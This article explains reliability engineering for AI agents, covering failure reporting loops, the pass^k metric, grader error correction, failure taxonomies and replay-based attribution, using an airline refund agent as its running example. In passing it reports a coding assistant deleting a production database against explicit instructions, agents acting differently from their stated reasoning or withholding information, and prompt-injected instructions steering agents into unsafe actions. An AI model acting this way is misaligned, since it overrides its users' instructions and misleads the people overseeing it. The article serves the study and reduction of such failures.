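# Using failure evidence to redesign AI systems for higher reliability

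## What reliability means and how redesign uses it

A computer system's reliability is its ability to keep doing correctly what its makers intended. To improve it, engineers collect the system's failures, look for the causes, change the system, and measure whether failures have become rarer. Aviation, nuclear power and the military have worked this way for decades. Developers can apply the same procedure to AI systems, particularly agents. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step, using software tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The rest of the agent is the harness, the ordinary software that supplies the model's prompts, tools, memory and checks. A redesign can change the model or the harness.

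### Faults, errors and failures

Computer scientists settled most of the vocabulary long before language models existed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable. Reliability, the continuity of correct service, is one part of dependability, alongside availability, safety, integrity and ease of maintenance. A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. A system that meets its written specification can still fail if the specification describes the job badly. A fault can cause an error, which is a wrong state inside the system, and the error leads to a failure if it reaches the user.

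Suppose an airline promises a refund to anyone who cancels at least 24 hours before departure, and a programmer writes the test as "more than 24 hours". That comparison is a fault, and it can stay dormant for months because hardly anyone cancels exactly 24 hours before departure. When a customer does, the program stores "not refundable" in the booking record, which is an error. The error leads to a failure when the refusal reaches the customer. A clerk who reads refusals before they go out might catch the error, and then the fault would do no harm.

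Avižienis and colleagues call the clerk's contribution fault tolerance, because it prevents the failure while the fault remains, and the programmer's correction of the comparison fault removal. They add fault prevention, which stops faults from being introduced, and fault forecasting, which estimates how many faults remain and what they are likely to cause. They define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so anyone who names a fault when redesigning a system is making a claim about causes that can be wrong.

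### The closed loop

Reliability engineers call the organised form of this work FRACAS, short for failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system. Somebody records each failure on a standard form, analysts look for the root cause, the makers change the design or the procedure, and somebody verifies that the change prevents the failure from recurring. In the airline's case, a complaint starts the report, an analyst finds the faulty comparison, and a programmer corrects it. Before the report is closed, a tester cancels a booking at exactly 24 hours to see whether the refund now goes through.

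The US Department of Defense (DoD) made the procedure uniform in July 1985 with *Failure Reporting, Analysis and Corrective Action System*. This standard implemented a requirement of another military standard, MIL-STD-785, and applied to hardware and its associated software. In December 1995, DoD replaced it with a handbook, *MIL-HDBK-2155*, which has separate provisions for reporting, analysis, verification of the failure, corrective action and close-out, and for a Failure Review Board. The handbook also requires contractors to report software problems found in tests and to check every report for accuracy.

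The loop therefore includes two checks, one to confirm that the reported failure is real and a later one to confirm that the fix works. Both are easy with the refund program because it always gives the same answer for the same booking.

### What changes when the system is a trained model

The airline could replace the program with a language-model agent that reads the refund policy and decides each case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton University study by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), describes a hypothetical agent of this kind that receives the same refund request five times, approves it three times and denies it twice.

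The decision comes from billions of numerical parameters that training adjusted together, and each can contribute to many other decisions, so no line of code contains the fault. The fault may well have a cause that an engineer could act on, such as an ambiguous sentence in the prompt or a gap in the training examples, but the engineer has to infer it from the system's behaviour.

Repairs are also harder to contain. A programmer who corrects one comparison can trace which other functions use it, but further training on refund cases changes parameters the model also uses for rebooking and baggage claims. An update that fixes the refund failures may therefore produce newly broken tasks, meaning tasks that succeeded before the change and fail after it.

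Results also vary between runs of the same case. Some of this variation is deliberate, since a language model normally picks each next piece of text partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Some variation remains even with the temperature set to zero, for which Rabanser and colleagues point to rounding in the arithmetic, the load on the server and the order in which the hardware schedules its calculations. This variation makes both checks in the loop less reliable. The system approves the refund in three runs out of five, so an engineer who tries once to reproduce the denial will probably see an approval, even though the customer's report was accurate. An engineer who makes a useless change and reruns the case once is just as likely to see an approval, and may close the report.

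Much of the harness, however, is ordinary software with ordinary faults, and the Princeton group found several in its own. According to the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the group's results website, the agent failed on every task that involved an Excel file because the harness was missing one import, a statement that loads a software library. The old loop works well for faults like this one, which was in one place in the code and caused the same failure every time.

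### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually report an agent's accuracy, the share of benchmark tasks on which it succeeds. Accuracy gives a deleted database the same weight as a formatting mistake. Rabanser and colleagues cite an assistant from the coding company Replit that deleted a production database against explicit instructions. Accuracy also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks and runs.

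A measure called pass^k shows the spread. It is the probability that all k runs of the same task succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p and the runs are independent, pass^k for that task is p^k. The benchmark's pass^k is the average over its tasks.

An agent that succeeds on every task with probability 0.9 has an accuracy of 90% and a pass^8 of 0.9^8, or about 0.43. An agent that always solves 90% of the tasks and never solves the rest has the same accuracy but a pass^8 of 0.9. Every other agent with 90% accuracy has a pass^8 between these two extremes. For example, one that always solves half the tasks and solves the other half with probability 0.8 has a pass^8 of about 0.58.

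The two extremes call for different redesigns. If success is a matter of chance on every task, eight attempts will almost certainly include a good one, and the engineer needs a way to recognise it. If an agent always fails a fixed set of tasks, more attempts don't help. Its developers can study those tasks or hand them to people, but until they do, customers who bring those tasks get no service, even if pass^8 is high. Systematic failures recur nearly every time the same task is run, while chance failures appear in only some runs. Most real agents presumably have both.

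### What the Princeton study measured

Reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues argue that this definition does not yet carry over to agents. An agent can reach the right result by an unsafe route, which leaves it unclear whether it failed. Nobody can list all the web pages, tools and requests an agent will encounter, so there is no operational profile (a known mix of tasks and their frequencies) from which to calculate a failure rate. The surrounding software and users' habits also keep changing. This argument is convincing for a general assistant but less so for an agent with one job, such as handling an airline's refunds, because the airline can log what customers ask and write down what counts as a wrong refund.

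What the study offers instead is twelve metrics in four dimensions, which its authors found recurring in the practice of aviation, nuclear power, car-making and other safety-critical industries:

- Consistency is the similarity of repeated runs of the same task in their outcome, in the actions the agent takes and in the resources it uses.
- Robustness is the share of its normal accuracy that an agent keeps when tools break, data formats change or a user rephrases the request.
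- Predictability is the match between the agent's stated confidence and its actual success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. The score excludes safety because an average would hide a rare catastrophe.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains general-assistant questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and the researchers used 165 of them. τ-bench simulates customer service tasks, including refunds, booking changes and cancellations. They used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed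 it. Further runs used five paraphrases of each instruction, tool calls with a 20% chance of failing, and altered names and date formats. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model, GPT-4o, checked the logs for rule violations.

Accuracy climbed steadily over the 24 months of releases, and overall reliability improved only a little. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and close to nil on GAIA, where Princeton found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable than their predecessors. The tracker's newest scores run from 16.7% to 80.0% for accuracy and from 0.69 to 0.87 for reliability. Three of its 15 agents show where the differences lie:

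| Score in Princeton's tracker | Least accurate agent | Most accurate agent | Most reliable agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 16.7% | 80.0% | 74.6% |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Consistency | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Predictability | 0.43 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.94 |

Some of the contrast between accuracy and reliability comes from the scales. Even the least accurate agent scores 0.92 on robustness, which leaves little room for improvement. Comparing how far each agent falls short of a perfect score is fairer. From the least to the most accurate agent, this shortfall shrinks by about three-quarters for accuracy and about half for reliability. Reliability still improves less than accuracy, but the difference is smaller than in the raw scores.

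About four-fifths of the gap in overall reliability between those two agents comes from predictability, which depends partly on accuracy. The predictability score is one minus the average squared difference between stated confidence and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so an agent that always claimed full confidence would get a score equal to its accuracy. Consistency, the dimension closest to what pass^k measures, differs by only 0.05 between the two agents.

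For each task, the outcome part of consistency equals (2p − 1)², where p is here the observed share of successful runs. It is 1 if all runs agree and 0 if they split evenly. An earlier formula, set out in Princeton's *Methodology*, gave zero to every task on which the five runs disagreed. Four outside readers spotted the mistake, and the corrected scores range from 0.55 to 0.87. However, five runs cannot split evenly, so even an agent whose success on each run was a coin toss would average 0.2. Steady failure also counts as consistent, so the least accurate agent scores 0.80, higher than ten of the other fourteen.

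Other results give a clearer idea of what a redesign would have to change. Most agents coped well with broken tools, yet many lost accuracy when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. Agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied the order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Confidence ratings have moved closer to true success rates, but they still separate successes from failures poorly. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation, the 15 agents score between 0.54 and 0.75.

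Two benchmarks, one harness for each and 26 customer-service tasks are a narrow base for claims about agents in general, as the authors concede. In *New Paper*, an essay on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also address the objection that reliability will stop mattering once accuracy is high enough. Arithmetic gives the objection some support, since pass^8 cannot fall below about 0.92 at 99% accuracy. They reply that high-stakes autonomous work would need between 99.9% and 99.999%, and they doubt that agents built on language models are on course for that, though they offer this as a judgement without measurements to support it. How much reliability matters depends on who sees the output first. An agent that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be useful to a programmer who reads everything it writes, but it would be a bad choice to run a refund desk alone.

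The study measures reliability but proposes no tested way to improve it. It recommends that developers design agents for reliability, and it finds the least progress in consistency and in separating successes from failures. The essay suggests one approach, which it labels speculative, in which agents try different strategies during development and then follow a fixed plan in use.

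## Collecting and ranking failures

Suppose the airline's refund agent gets 50 complaints in a month. That is 2.5% of requests if it handled 2,000, but only 0.025% if it handled 200,000. The airline can't tell from the complaints alone which is the case, or how many customers received too much money and didn't report it. To learn how often the agent fails, and later whether a redesign has helped, the airline needs a sample of tasks whose size and origin it knows.

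### What to record

The sample should match the operational profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions in real use. The idea comes from conventional software engineering. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021) credits it to Musa's 1993 work and applies it to neural networks.

A system's failure rate is the average of its failure probabilities on each kind of task in its profile, weighted by how often each kind occurs. In *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, Zhao (2026) concludes that the same model can be reliable for one user and unreliable for another. Zhao cites an evaluation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If 80% of a user's tasks resemble the first test and 20% resemble the second, the model fails on about 16% of that user's tasks.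 With the opposite mix, it fails on about 38%.

The simplest way to follow the profile is to draw tasks at random from the log of real requests. Most of these will be easy, so testers may want to add more difficult ones, which they can do if they reweight the results afterwards. Suppose 1% of refund requests fall close to the 24-hour deadline, and the airline tests 500 of these and 500 ordinary ones. The agent fails on 100 of the near-deadline requests and 10 of the ordinary ones. The raw failure rate is 11%, but the rate in real use is 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 2%, or about 2.2%.

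The airline should keep the full trace of every task in the sample, including successes, because a pass or fail alone gives analysts little from which to infer a cause. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide a trace into inputs (the task, instructions and available tools), execution (the sequence of model outputs, tool calls and error messages) and outputs (the final answer and the grading, including the rules the grader applied).

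The record should also include the versions of the model, the prompt and the rest of the harness. Zhao recommends tracking the grader's version separately, since a stricter grader raises the measured failure rate even if the agent hasn't changed.

Someone also has to decide beforehand what counts as one task, what counts as a failure and how bad each failure is. If the refund agent passes a difficult case to a clerk, the airline might consider that a failure or the intended outcome. Rabanser and colleagues weight rule violations by severity, at 0.25, 0.5 or 1. In Zhao's example, the owner of a customer-support system accepts it only if there is 95% confidence that serious failures affect fewer than 2.5% of billing conversations. The threshold is hypothetical, but a claim in that form specifies the users, the unit, the severity and the required evidence, so a test could show that it is false.

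### How the usual sources distort the picture

Customers report failures that they notice and mind, so one who gets twice the refund they were owed probably won't complain. Many such errors could go unreported, because wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation that Rabanser and colleagues found on τ-bench. People also overlook errors. In an experiment that Zhao cites, participants missed some of the wrong answers that language models gave, particularly on difficult questions. Zhao calls user feedback selective but gives no figure for how selective, and without one nobody can convert a complaint rate into a failure rate. Complaints are still a good way to discover kinds of failure that no tester had thought of.

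Incident reports favour severe failures even more strongly. In *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021) linked 72 of the 126 incidents in the AI Incident Database to reliability, and 29 of those 72 (40%) involved deaths or injuries. The database draws mainly on news reports, and journalists are more likely to cover failures that hurt somebody, so the 40% figure can't be applied to AI failures in general. The database can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because nobody counts the uses in which nothing went wrong.

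Benchmarks have a known number of attempts, but designers often choose tasks for difficulty, and some tasks are defective. Kirgis and colleagues examined all 50 airline tasks in τ-bench and found problems in 25. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing these tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%. Some increase was inevitable because the researchers first looked for tasks that nearly every agent failed, but they also checked each task by hand. An engineer who trusted the original scores would have spent much of their time looking in the agent for faults that were in the benchmark.

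Developers also write tests to provoke failures. These find faults faster than random sampling, but they are a poor guide to how often failures occur in operation. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) warn in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* that such tests can use up the testing budget on inputs the system will hardly ever receive.

OpenAI has compared the two approaches on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. A grader then counted the misbehaviour. They compared this method with testing on a set of prompts that had caused misbehaviour before. For kinds of misbehaviour that both methods covered and whose frequency changed by a factor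 of at least 1.5 after release, the random sample correctly predicted an increase or decrease 92% of the time. The selected prompts did so 54% of the time, which is close to chance.

The random sample predicted exact rates less well. For GPT-5.4, it was no better overall than assuming that the rates had not changed since the previous model. One prediction was too low by a factor of 21, apparently mostly because the simulation didn't closely match the conditions of real use. The same kind of grader scored both the predictions and the real conversations, so mistakes it made in both would not show up as prediction errors. Random sampling is also little use for very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) puts the limit at about one in 200,000 messages and recommends targeted tests for anything rarer.

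### Separating systematic from chance failures

A single run can't show whether an agent that failed a task would fail it again. In *ComponentBench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, GPT-5 mini attempted the same 278 tasks twice with the same harness. It passed 52.5% both times, yet 17.3% of the tasks had a different outcome in the second run. About 24 tasks went from success to failure, and about 24 went from failure to success.

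Running each task several times separates systematic failures from chance failures. According to *Capable but Unreliable* (2026), 22.5% of model-task combinations on the Toolathlon benchmark produced both successes and failures. In these cases the model can do the task, so choosing the best of several runs can help. An agent that fails every time may lack a tool, information or a skill.

Even a perfect method for picking the best of several runs can rescue only the tasks with mixed results. In *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026), which ran each task three times, between 7 and 22 tasks had mixed results, depending on the model, while GPT-4o failed 41 tasks every time. The paper concludes that most of the remaining failures need a change of architecture.

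Three failed runs are weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. An agent that succeeds one time in five will fail three runs in a row about half the time, and five in a row about a third of the time, so some tasks that look hopeless are only difficult. It is just as easy to overlook an occasional failure, since an agent that fails a task one time in ten will pass all five runs 59% of the time.

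To save money, the airline could rerun only the tasks that failed. If the agent failed on 160 of 2,000 tasks, rerunning each failed task five times would take 800 runs instead of the 10,000 needed for all tasks. This is enough to sort the failures already found, but it misses tasks that succeeded the first time by chance and will fail later. Each rerun also has to start from the original state of the booking database, or the refund will already have been paid.

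### When the grader is wrong

The count of failures depends on a grader, which may be a person, a language model, or a program that compares results with an answer key. When failures are rare, even a good grader can report almost as many false failures as real ones. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 runs truly fail, and that the grader catches every failure but also wrongly flags 1% of the good runs. It reports 100 real failures and 99 false ones, so an engineer who investigates every report will spend about half the time on runs that didn't fail.

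Real graders can err more than 1% of the time. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a task in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, in which a user cancels two flight reservations and asks for the total cost of the others. The agent correctly answered $708, but the answer key listed $1,628, which included the cancelled flights. Repeated runs don't expose this kind of mistake because the grader rejects the correct answer every time, which makes the error look like a systematic failure of the agent.

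*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two language models read every trace, and two groups of people reviewed all the runs on which the models disagreed, plus 30 others. The benchmarks' verdicts were wrong in 15.3% of the runs (95% confidence interval 10.4% to 22.0%). In about two-thirds of these cases the agent had succeeded. In the rest the task was impossible, such as finding the battery level of a machine that reported no battery. The error rate ranged from zero in 24 runs on WorkArena, which checks database records, to 21.7% on two web benchmarks. Because the audit covered only recorded failures, it can't show how many real failures the benchmarks scored as successes.

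If the grader's error rates are known, a simple formula corrects the total. Let q be the share of runs that the grader flags, h the share of real failures that it flags, and f the share of good runs that it flags by mistake. The flagged runs are the real failures it catches plus its false alarms, so q = ph + (1 − p)f, where p is the true failure rate. Solving for p gives

p = (q − f) / (h − f).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives in this form for failure rates. In the example above, q is 1.99%, f is 1% and h is 100%, and the formula returns the true rate of 1%.

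To estimate h and f, people have to label a set of runs and compare their labels with the grader's. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives such figures for GPT-5.4, which judged whether points from two peer reviews were similar. The model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly accepted 3 of 94 dissimilar ones, so h is 0.871 and f is 0.032. If a grader with these error rates flagged 10% of the refund agent's runs, the corrected failure rate would be about 8%.

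At low failure rates, the corrected rate is sensitive to small changes in the number of false alarms. If the same grader flagged 4% of runs, the corrected rate would be about 1%. If it had made two false alarms among the 94 pairs instead of three, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and with four it would be below zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the estimate is also unstable when h is barely larger than f, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero. The correction also assumes that the grader's error rates are the same for all runs, but it may well be worse on long conversations than on short ones.

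*Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026), a small study by the company Lumivate, had people read conversations from a live agent that takes food and drink orders. In one batch of 100 conversations, these readers confirmed 23 defects. The automatic quality gate had flagged none of the conversations, so no correction to its results could recover the failure rate.

The cause was that the gate reacted only to crashes and a few fixed checks. It ignored the possible bugs that a language model had noted in 125 of 220 conversations in one set. The model also had only three categories for scoring problems. It noted 114 problems with the shopping cart or with the customer's confirmation of an order, and filed 113 of them under "brand voice". Ranking the failures by category would therefore have led developers to change the agent's tone first.

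The formula corrects only the total and can't identify which reports are false. Before ranking causes, people still need to read the flagged runs, or a random sample of them, and some of the runs that passed.

### Ranking the causes

Once analysts have assigned the failures to causes, they need to decide which cause to tackle first. The number of faults is a bad guide because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Zhao recalls a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2.

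Engineers ranked failures long before they had detailed logs. In failure mode and effects analysis, which the US military described in a 1949 procedure, a team lists how each part of a system could fail and what would follow. In a common version, the team rates each failure's severity, its probability and the difficulty of detecting it in time, then multiplies the ratings to get a risk priority number. Multiplying the ratings treats them as measurements. On five-point scales, a catastrophe that almost never happens (5 × 1) gets the same score as a constant nuisance (1 × 5) if both are equally hard to detect. In 2019, American and German car industry groups replaced the number in their joint handbook with a priority for action for each failure.

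With a proper sample, the airline can replace the frequency ratings with counts. The older method remains useful for failures that haven't happened yet. If the agent leaks a passenger's data once in 10,000 tasks, a sample of 2,000 will contain no leak 82% of the time, and a ranking based on counts alone would omit it. The detection rating is also worth keeping, since an overpaid customer is unlikely to alert anyone.

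Ranking failures by frequency, severity, or expected gain can produce three different orders. Expected gain also takes into account how much of the problem a fix would remove. In this invented example, the refund agent fails on 160 of 2,000 sampled tasks, and analysts have found causes for 128 of the failures.

| Cause | Failures | Average cost | Share the fix removes | Failures removed | Cost removed |
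|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous rule in the prompt | 64 | $20 | 1/2 | 32 | $640 |
| Booking tool times out | 48 | $5 | 3/4 | 36 | $180 |
| Agent miscalculates the fare | 16 | $200 | 3/4 | 12 | $2,400 |

The ambiguous rule causes the most failures, but an airline that wants fewer failures would start with the time-outs, because fixing them would remove the most. Fixing the fare calculation would save the most money, so an airline would start there if its priority were reducing losses.

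These rankings are less exact than they look. The ambiguous rule accounts for 40% of the sampled failures, but with only 160 failures, the true share could easily be anywhere from 32% to 48%, even if the analysts identified every cause correctly. The share of failures that a fix will remove is usually a guess until somebody tries the fix.

### What a fix is worth

The table leaves out tasks that a fix breaks. A new sentence in the prompt that settles one ambiguous rule may confuse the agent about another. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) reports that well-meant additions to a prompt improved some behaviours and worsened others. The affected behaviours included producing correctly formatted data and following instructions. Zhang and colleagues found that several problems in a later batch of their ordering agent's conversations were regressions of earlier fixes.

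The expected failure rate after a set of fixes is

p′ = p(1 − Σ sᵢeᵢ) + r,

where p is the old failure rate, sᵢ is the share of failures due to cause i, eᵢ is the fraction of those failures that the fix removes, and r is the rate of newly broken tasks as a share of all tasks. The formula assigns each failure to a single cause. If two faults can each produce the same failure on their own, repairing one of them changes nothing, and the formula promises too much.

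For the refund agent, p is 160/2,000, or 8%. The ambiguous rule causes 40% of the failures and the fix removes half of those, so s is 0.4 and e is 0.5. If the fix broke no other tasks, the new failure rate would be 8% × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 6.4%. But if the new prompt also breaks 0.6% of all tasks, the rate is 7.0%, because the fix removes 32 failures and adds 12, leaving 140. The new failures cancel more than a third of the benefit. The remaining gain is only one percentage point, so the airline needs a careful test to distinguish it from luck.

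Counting newly broken tasks requires repeated runs as well. In the *ComponentBench* comparison, about 24 of 278 tasks went from success to failure between two runs of an unchanged agent. Someone who had changed the prompt between the runs might have reported that the change broke 8.6% of the tasks and repaired just as many others. Running both versions several times and comparing how often each task fails gives a better estimate.

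A fix can easily do more harm than good because successful tasks far outnumber failures. The refund agent succeeded on 1,840 tasks before the change, and breaking 32 of them, or 1.7%, would cancel out the fix. This margin shrinks as the agent improves. At a failure rate of 1%, a fix that removes a fifth of the failures prevents only 4 failures in 2,000 tasks, and breaking 4 of the 1,980 successful tasks would cancel it out.

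## Finding what caused a failure

Methods for finding why an airline's refund agent failed differ mainly in how rigorously they test a suspected cause. Reading the trace of a failed run suggests causes without testing them. Restoring the run to an earlier point, changing one thing and letting the agent continue can show whether that change would have prevented the failure.

### Labels from finished traces

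Analysts usually start by reading traces and sorting the failures into types. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan et al., 2025) defines 14 types in its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). The taxonomy covers systems in which several language-model agents work together, such as ChatDev, whose agents play the staff of a software company.

Six experts read 150 traces from five such systems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines, and each expert spent over 20 hours on them. They began without a list of categories, noted each kind of misbehaviour, compared it with those they had already found, and stopped when further traces showed no new kinds. Three annotators then labelled the same five traces independently, discussed their disagreements and revised the category definitions. They did this three times, using different traces each time.

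By the end, the annotators' agreement had reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa equals (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the share of cases on which annotators agree and c is the share on which they would agree by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

For the full collection of 1,642 traces, the researchers gave the definitions and some labelled examples to OpenAI's o1 model. Its agreement with human experts was lower, at a kappa of 0.77. It found 77% of the failures that people had labelled, and 83% of the labels it assigned were right. It produced this distribution:

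| Category | Failure mode | Share |
|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't recognise that the task is complete | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Loses earlier context | 2.8% |
| | Disobeys its assigned role | 1.5% |
| Coordination between agents | Acts differently from its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Makes a wrong assumption instead of asking | 6.8% |
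| | Restarts the conversation unexpectedly | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds important information | 0.85% |
| Checking the result | Checks incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks incompletely or not at all | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of labels, not the proportion of runs with each problem. They also depend on which systems the traces came from, since three of the seven supplied 83% of them.

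Readers can agree closely on how to label a behaviour even if that behaviour didn't cause the failure. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) point out that MAST's verification failures often appear in successful runs too. Suppose the refund agent skips its final check in 60% of failed runs. If it also skips the check in 58% of successful runs, the 60% figure is weak evidence that skipping the check causes failures.

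Comparing failures with successes exposes that mistake, but a behaviour that does occur more often in failed runs can still be a symptom. Repeating steps is the most common label in MAST, and an agent may well repeat a step because the booking tool isn't responding. Limiting repetitions would end those runs sooner, but customers still wouldn't get their refunds.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp met a related problem when they studied which route most often carried the malicious instructions that led agents to take unsafe actions. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but the benchmark's designers had used that route in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify. The high share of successful attacks is therefore not enough reason to focus defences there. After adjustment for the type of behaviour and attack, the odds ratio between service responses and local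 files was 1.15, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data can't show that either route was more dangerous.

Labels are still a cheap source of hypotheses, and Cemri and colleagues went on to test some of theirs by redesigning ChatDev.

### Naming the decisive step

An engineer who knows the type of a failure still doesn't know where in the run to intervene. Failure attribution is the attempt to identify the responsible step or component. Its usual target is the decisive error, which *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines as the earliest action whose correction would reverse the failure. If several errors are jointly responsible and no single correction is enough, it chooses the one whose correction would help most. If the refund agent opens an outdated policy at step 5, miscalculates the refund at step 12 and pays it at step 20, the decisive error is at step 5.

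Shaokun Zhang and colleagues introduced the best-known benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs, each labelled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. A language model reads the transcript and has to name the decisive step. The benchmark has two parts, one with 126 runs that average 9 steps and another with 58 runs that average 29.

Early results were poor. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best step-level accuracy at about 14%. Wang and colleagues cite accuracy falling from around 15% on 10-step traces to almost zero on traces of about 100 steps.

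Newer models do better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models identified the labelled step in 43% to 52% of the short runs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. These percentages are consistent with test sets of only 63 short runs and 28 long ones. If so, the best result on long runs was 11 correct out of 28, and the true accuracy could be from about 24% to 58%.

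The consequences of an error often look worse than the error itself, which makes the cause of a failure harder to find. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows a run in which the agent clicks on the wrong link at step 12 and then makes several failed attempts to recover. These attempts are more conspicuous than the click, which looks harmless. The paper's method, SOAP, gives each step an error score based on a language model's internal representation of that step. It then passes some of each later step's score back to the earlier steps it appears to depend on.

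With the small open model Qwen3.5-9B, SOAP found the labelled step in 48% of the short Who&When runs and 34% of the long ones. When given the whole transcript and asked for the step, the same model found it in 17% of the short runs and 11% of the long ones. SOAP needs no step labels for its reference data, but the researchers used labelled runs to choose its settings.

Zheng and colleagues also found useful information inside models that answered badly. A simple classifier trained on the internal activations of Qwen 7B picked the right step in 48% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in 14% at best.

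All these figures measure agreement with a label, and the label may be questionable. In the refund example, correcting the calculation at step 12 might fix the run just as well as opening the right policy at step 5, but a benchmark that accepts only step 5 would mark an answer of step 12 wrong.

Labels can also follow a pattern that lets a program score well without reading the transcript. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on the suites they examined. The same rule did little better than chance on the failures whose decisive step they could confirm by replay. Canale and Soulis (2026) cite this result in *ReplayRCA*, a preprint, as a reason to stop scoring diagnoses against labels.

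According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, Who&When Pro, a 2026 successor to Who&When, produced 12,326 labels by replaying runs up to a chosen step, inserting one error and letting the run continue. The labels don't depend on an annotator's judgement because the step with the inserted error is already known. However, inserted errors may differ from those agents make by themselves. The models under test also still work from a transcript, so their answers remain untested guesses about what a correction would do.

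### Replay and placebo reruns

Replay tests a correction by carrying it out. For a failed refund, an engineer would proceed as follows:

1. Choose a step and propose a different action for it.
2. Restore the conversation and a copy of the booking database to their state just before that step.
3. Carry out the new action, show the agent the result and let it finish the task by itself.
4. Repeat this several times and record the share of successes.
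5. Restore the same state again, carry out the agent's original action and let it finish, the same number of times.

The last step is the placebo rerun. It is necessary because the agent's output is partly random, so the agent might have recovered on a second attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis define a correction's score, which they call causal repair, as

causal repair = s(correction) − s(placebo),

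where s is the share of continuations that succeed. They use five continuations for each.

In one example, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The run took 44 steps and failed because the final email was missing or incomplete. Several models proposed a different email at step 43. With that email, the agent succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one out of five for the placebo, a causal repair of +80 points. Two models instead had the agent look up an order at step 34, which led to three successes, compared with none for the placebo (+60). Another model changed a refund at step 42, which made the result worse, with no successes compared with three for the placebo (−60).

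Five continuations are too few to settle a single case. Even a result of three successes against none could be chance. Randomly splitting three successes and seven failures into two groups of five would put all three successes in the same group one time in six. Five may be enough for a benchmark that averages over dozens of failures, but an engineer who wants to know whether a particular correction works should run more.

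The placebo also has to start from the same step as the correction, because the chance of recovery depends on where the agent restarts. Canale and Soulis found that their failed runs recovered 3.5% of the time on average when restarted from the first irreversible action, but 27.7% of the time when restarted from a random step. The first figure is probably somewhat too low, because they used the same reruns to exclude failures that recovered often. Without a placebo, a useless correction at a random step would appear to repair more than a quarter of the failures.

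Replay is also possible without a proposed correction. In Shah's method, the agent redoes the decision at one step, with the same model and information, and then continues. Repeating this many times shows how much the outcome depends on that decision. However, restarting at an early step also lets the agent redo every later decision, so an unimportant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which redoing the decision still has a measurable effect.

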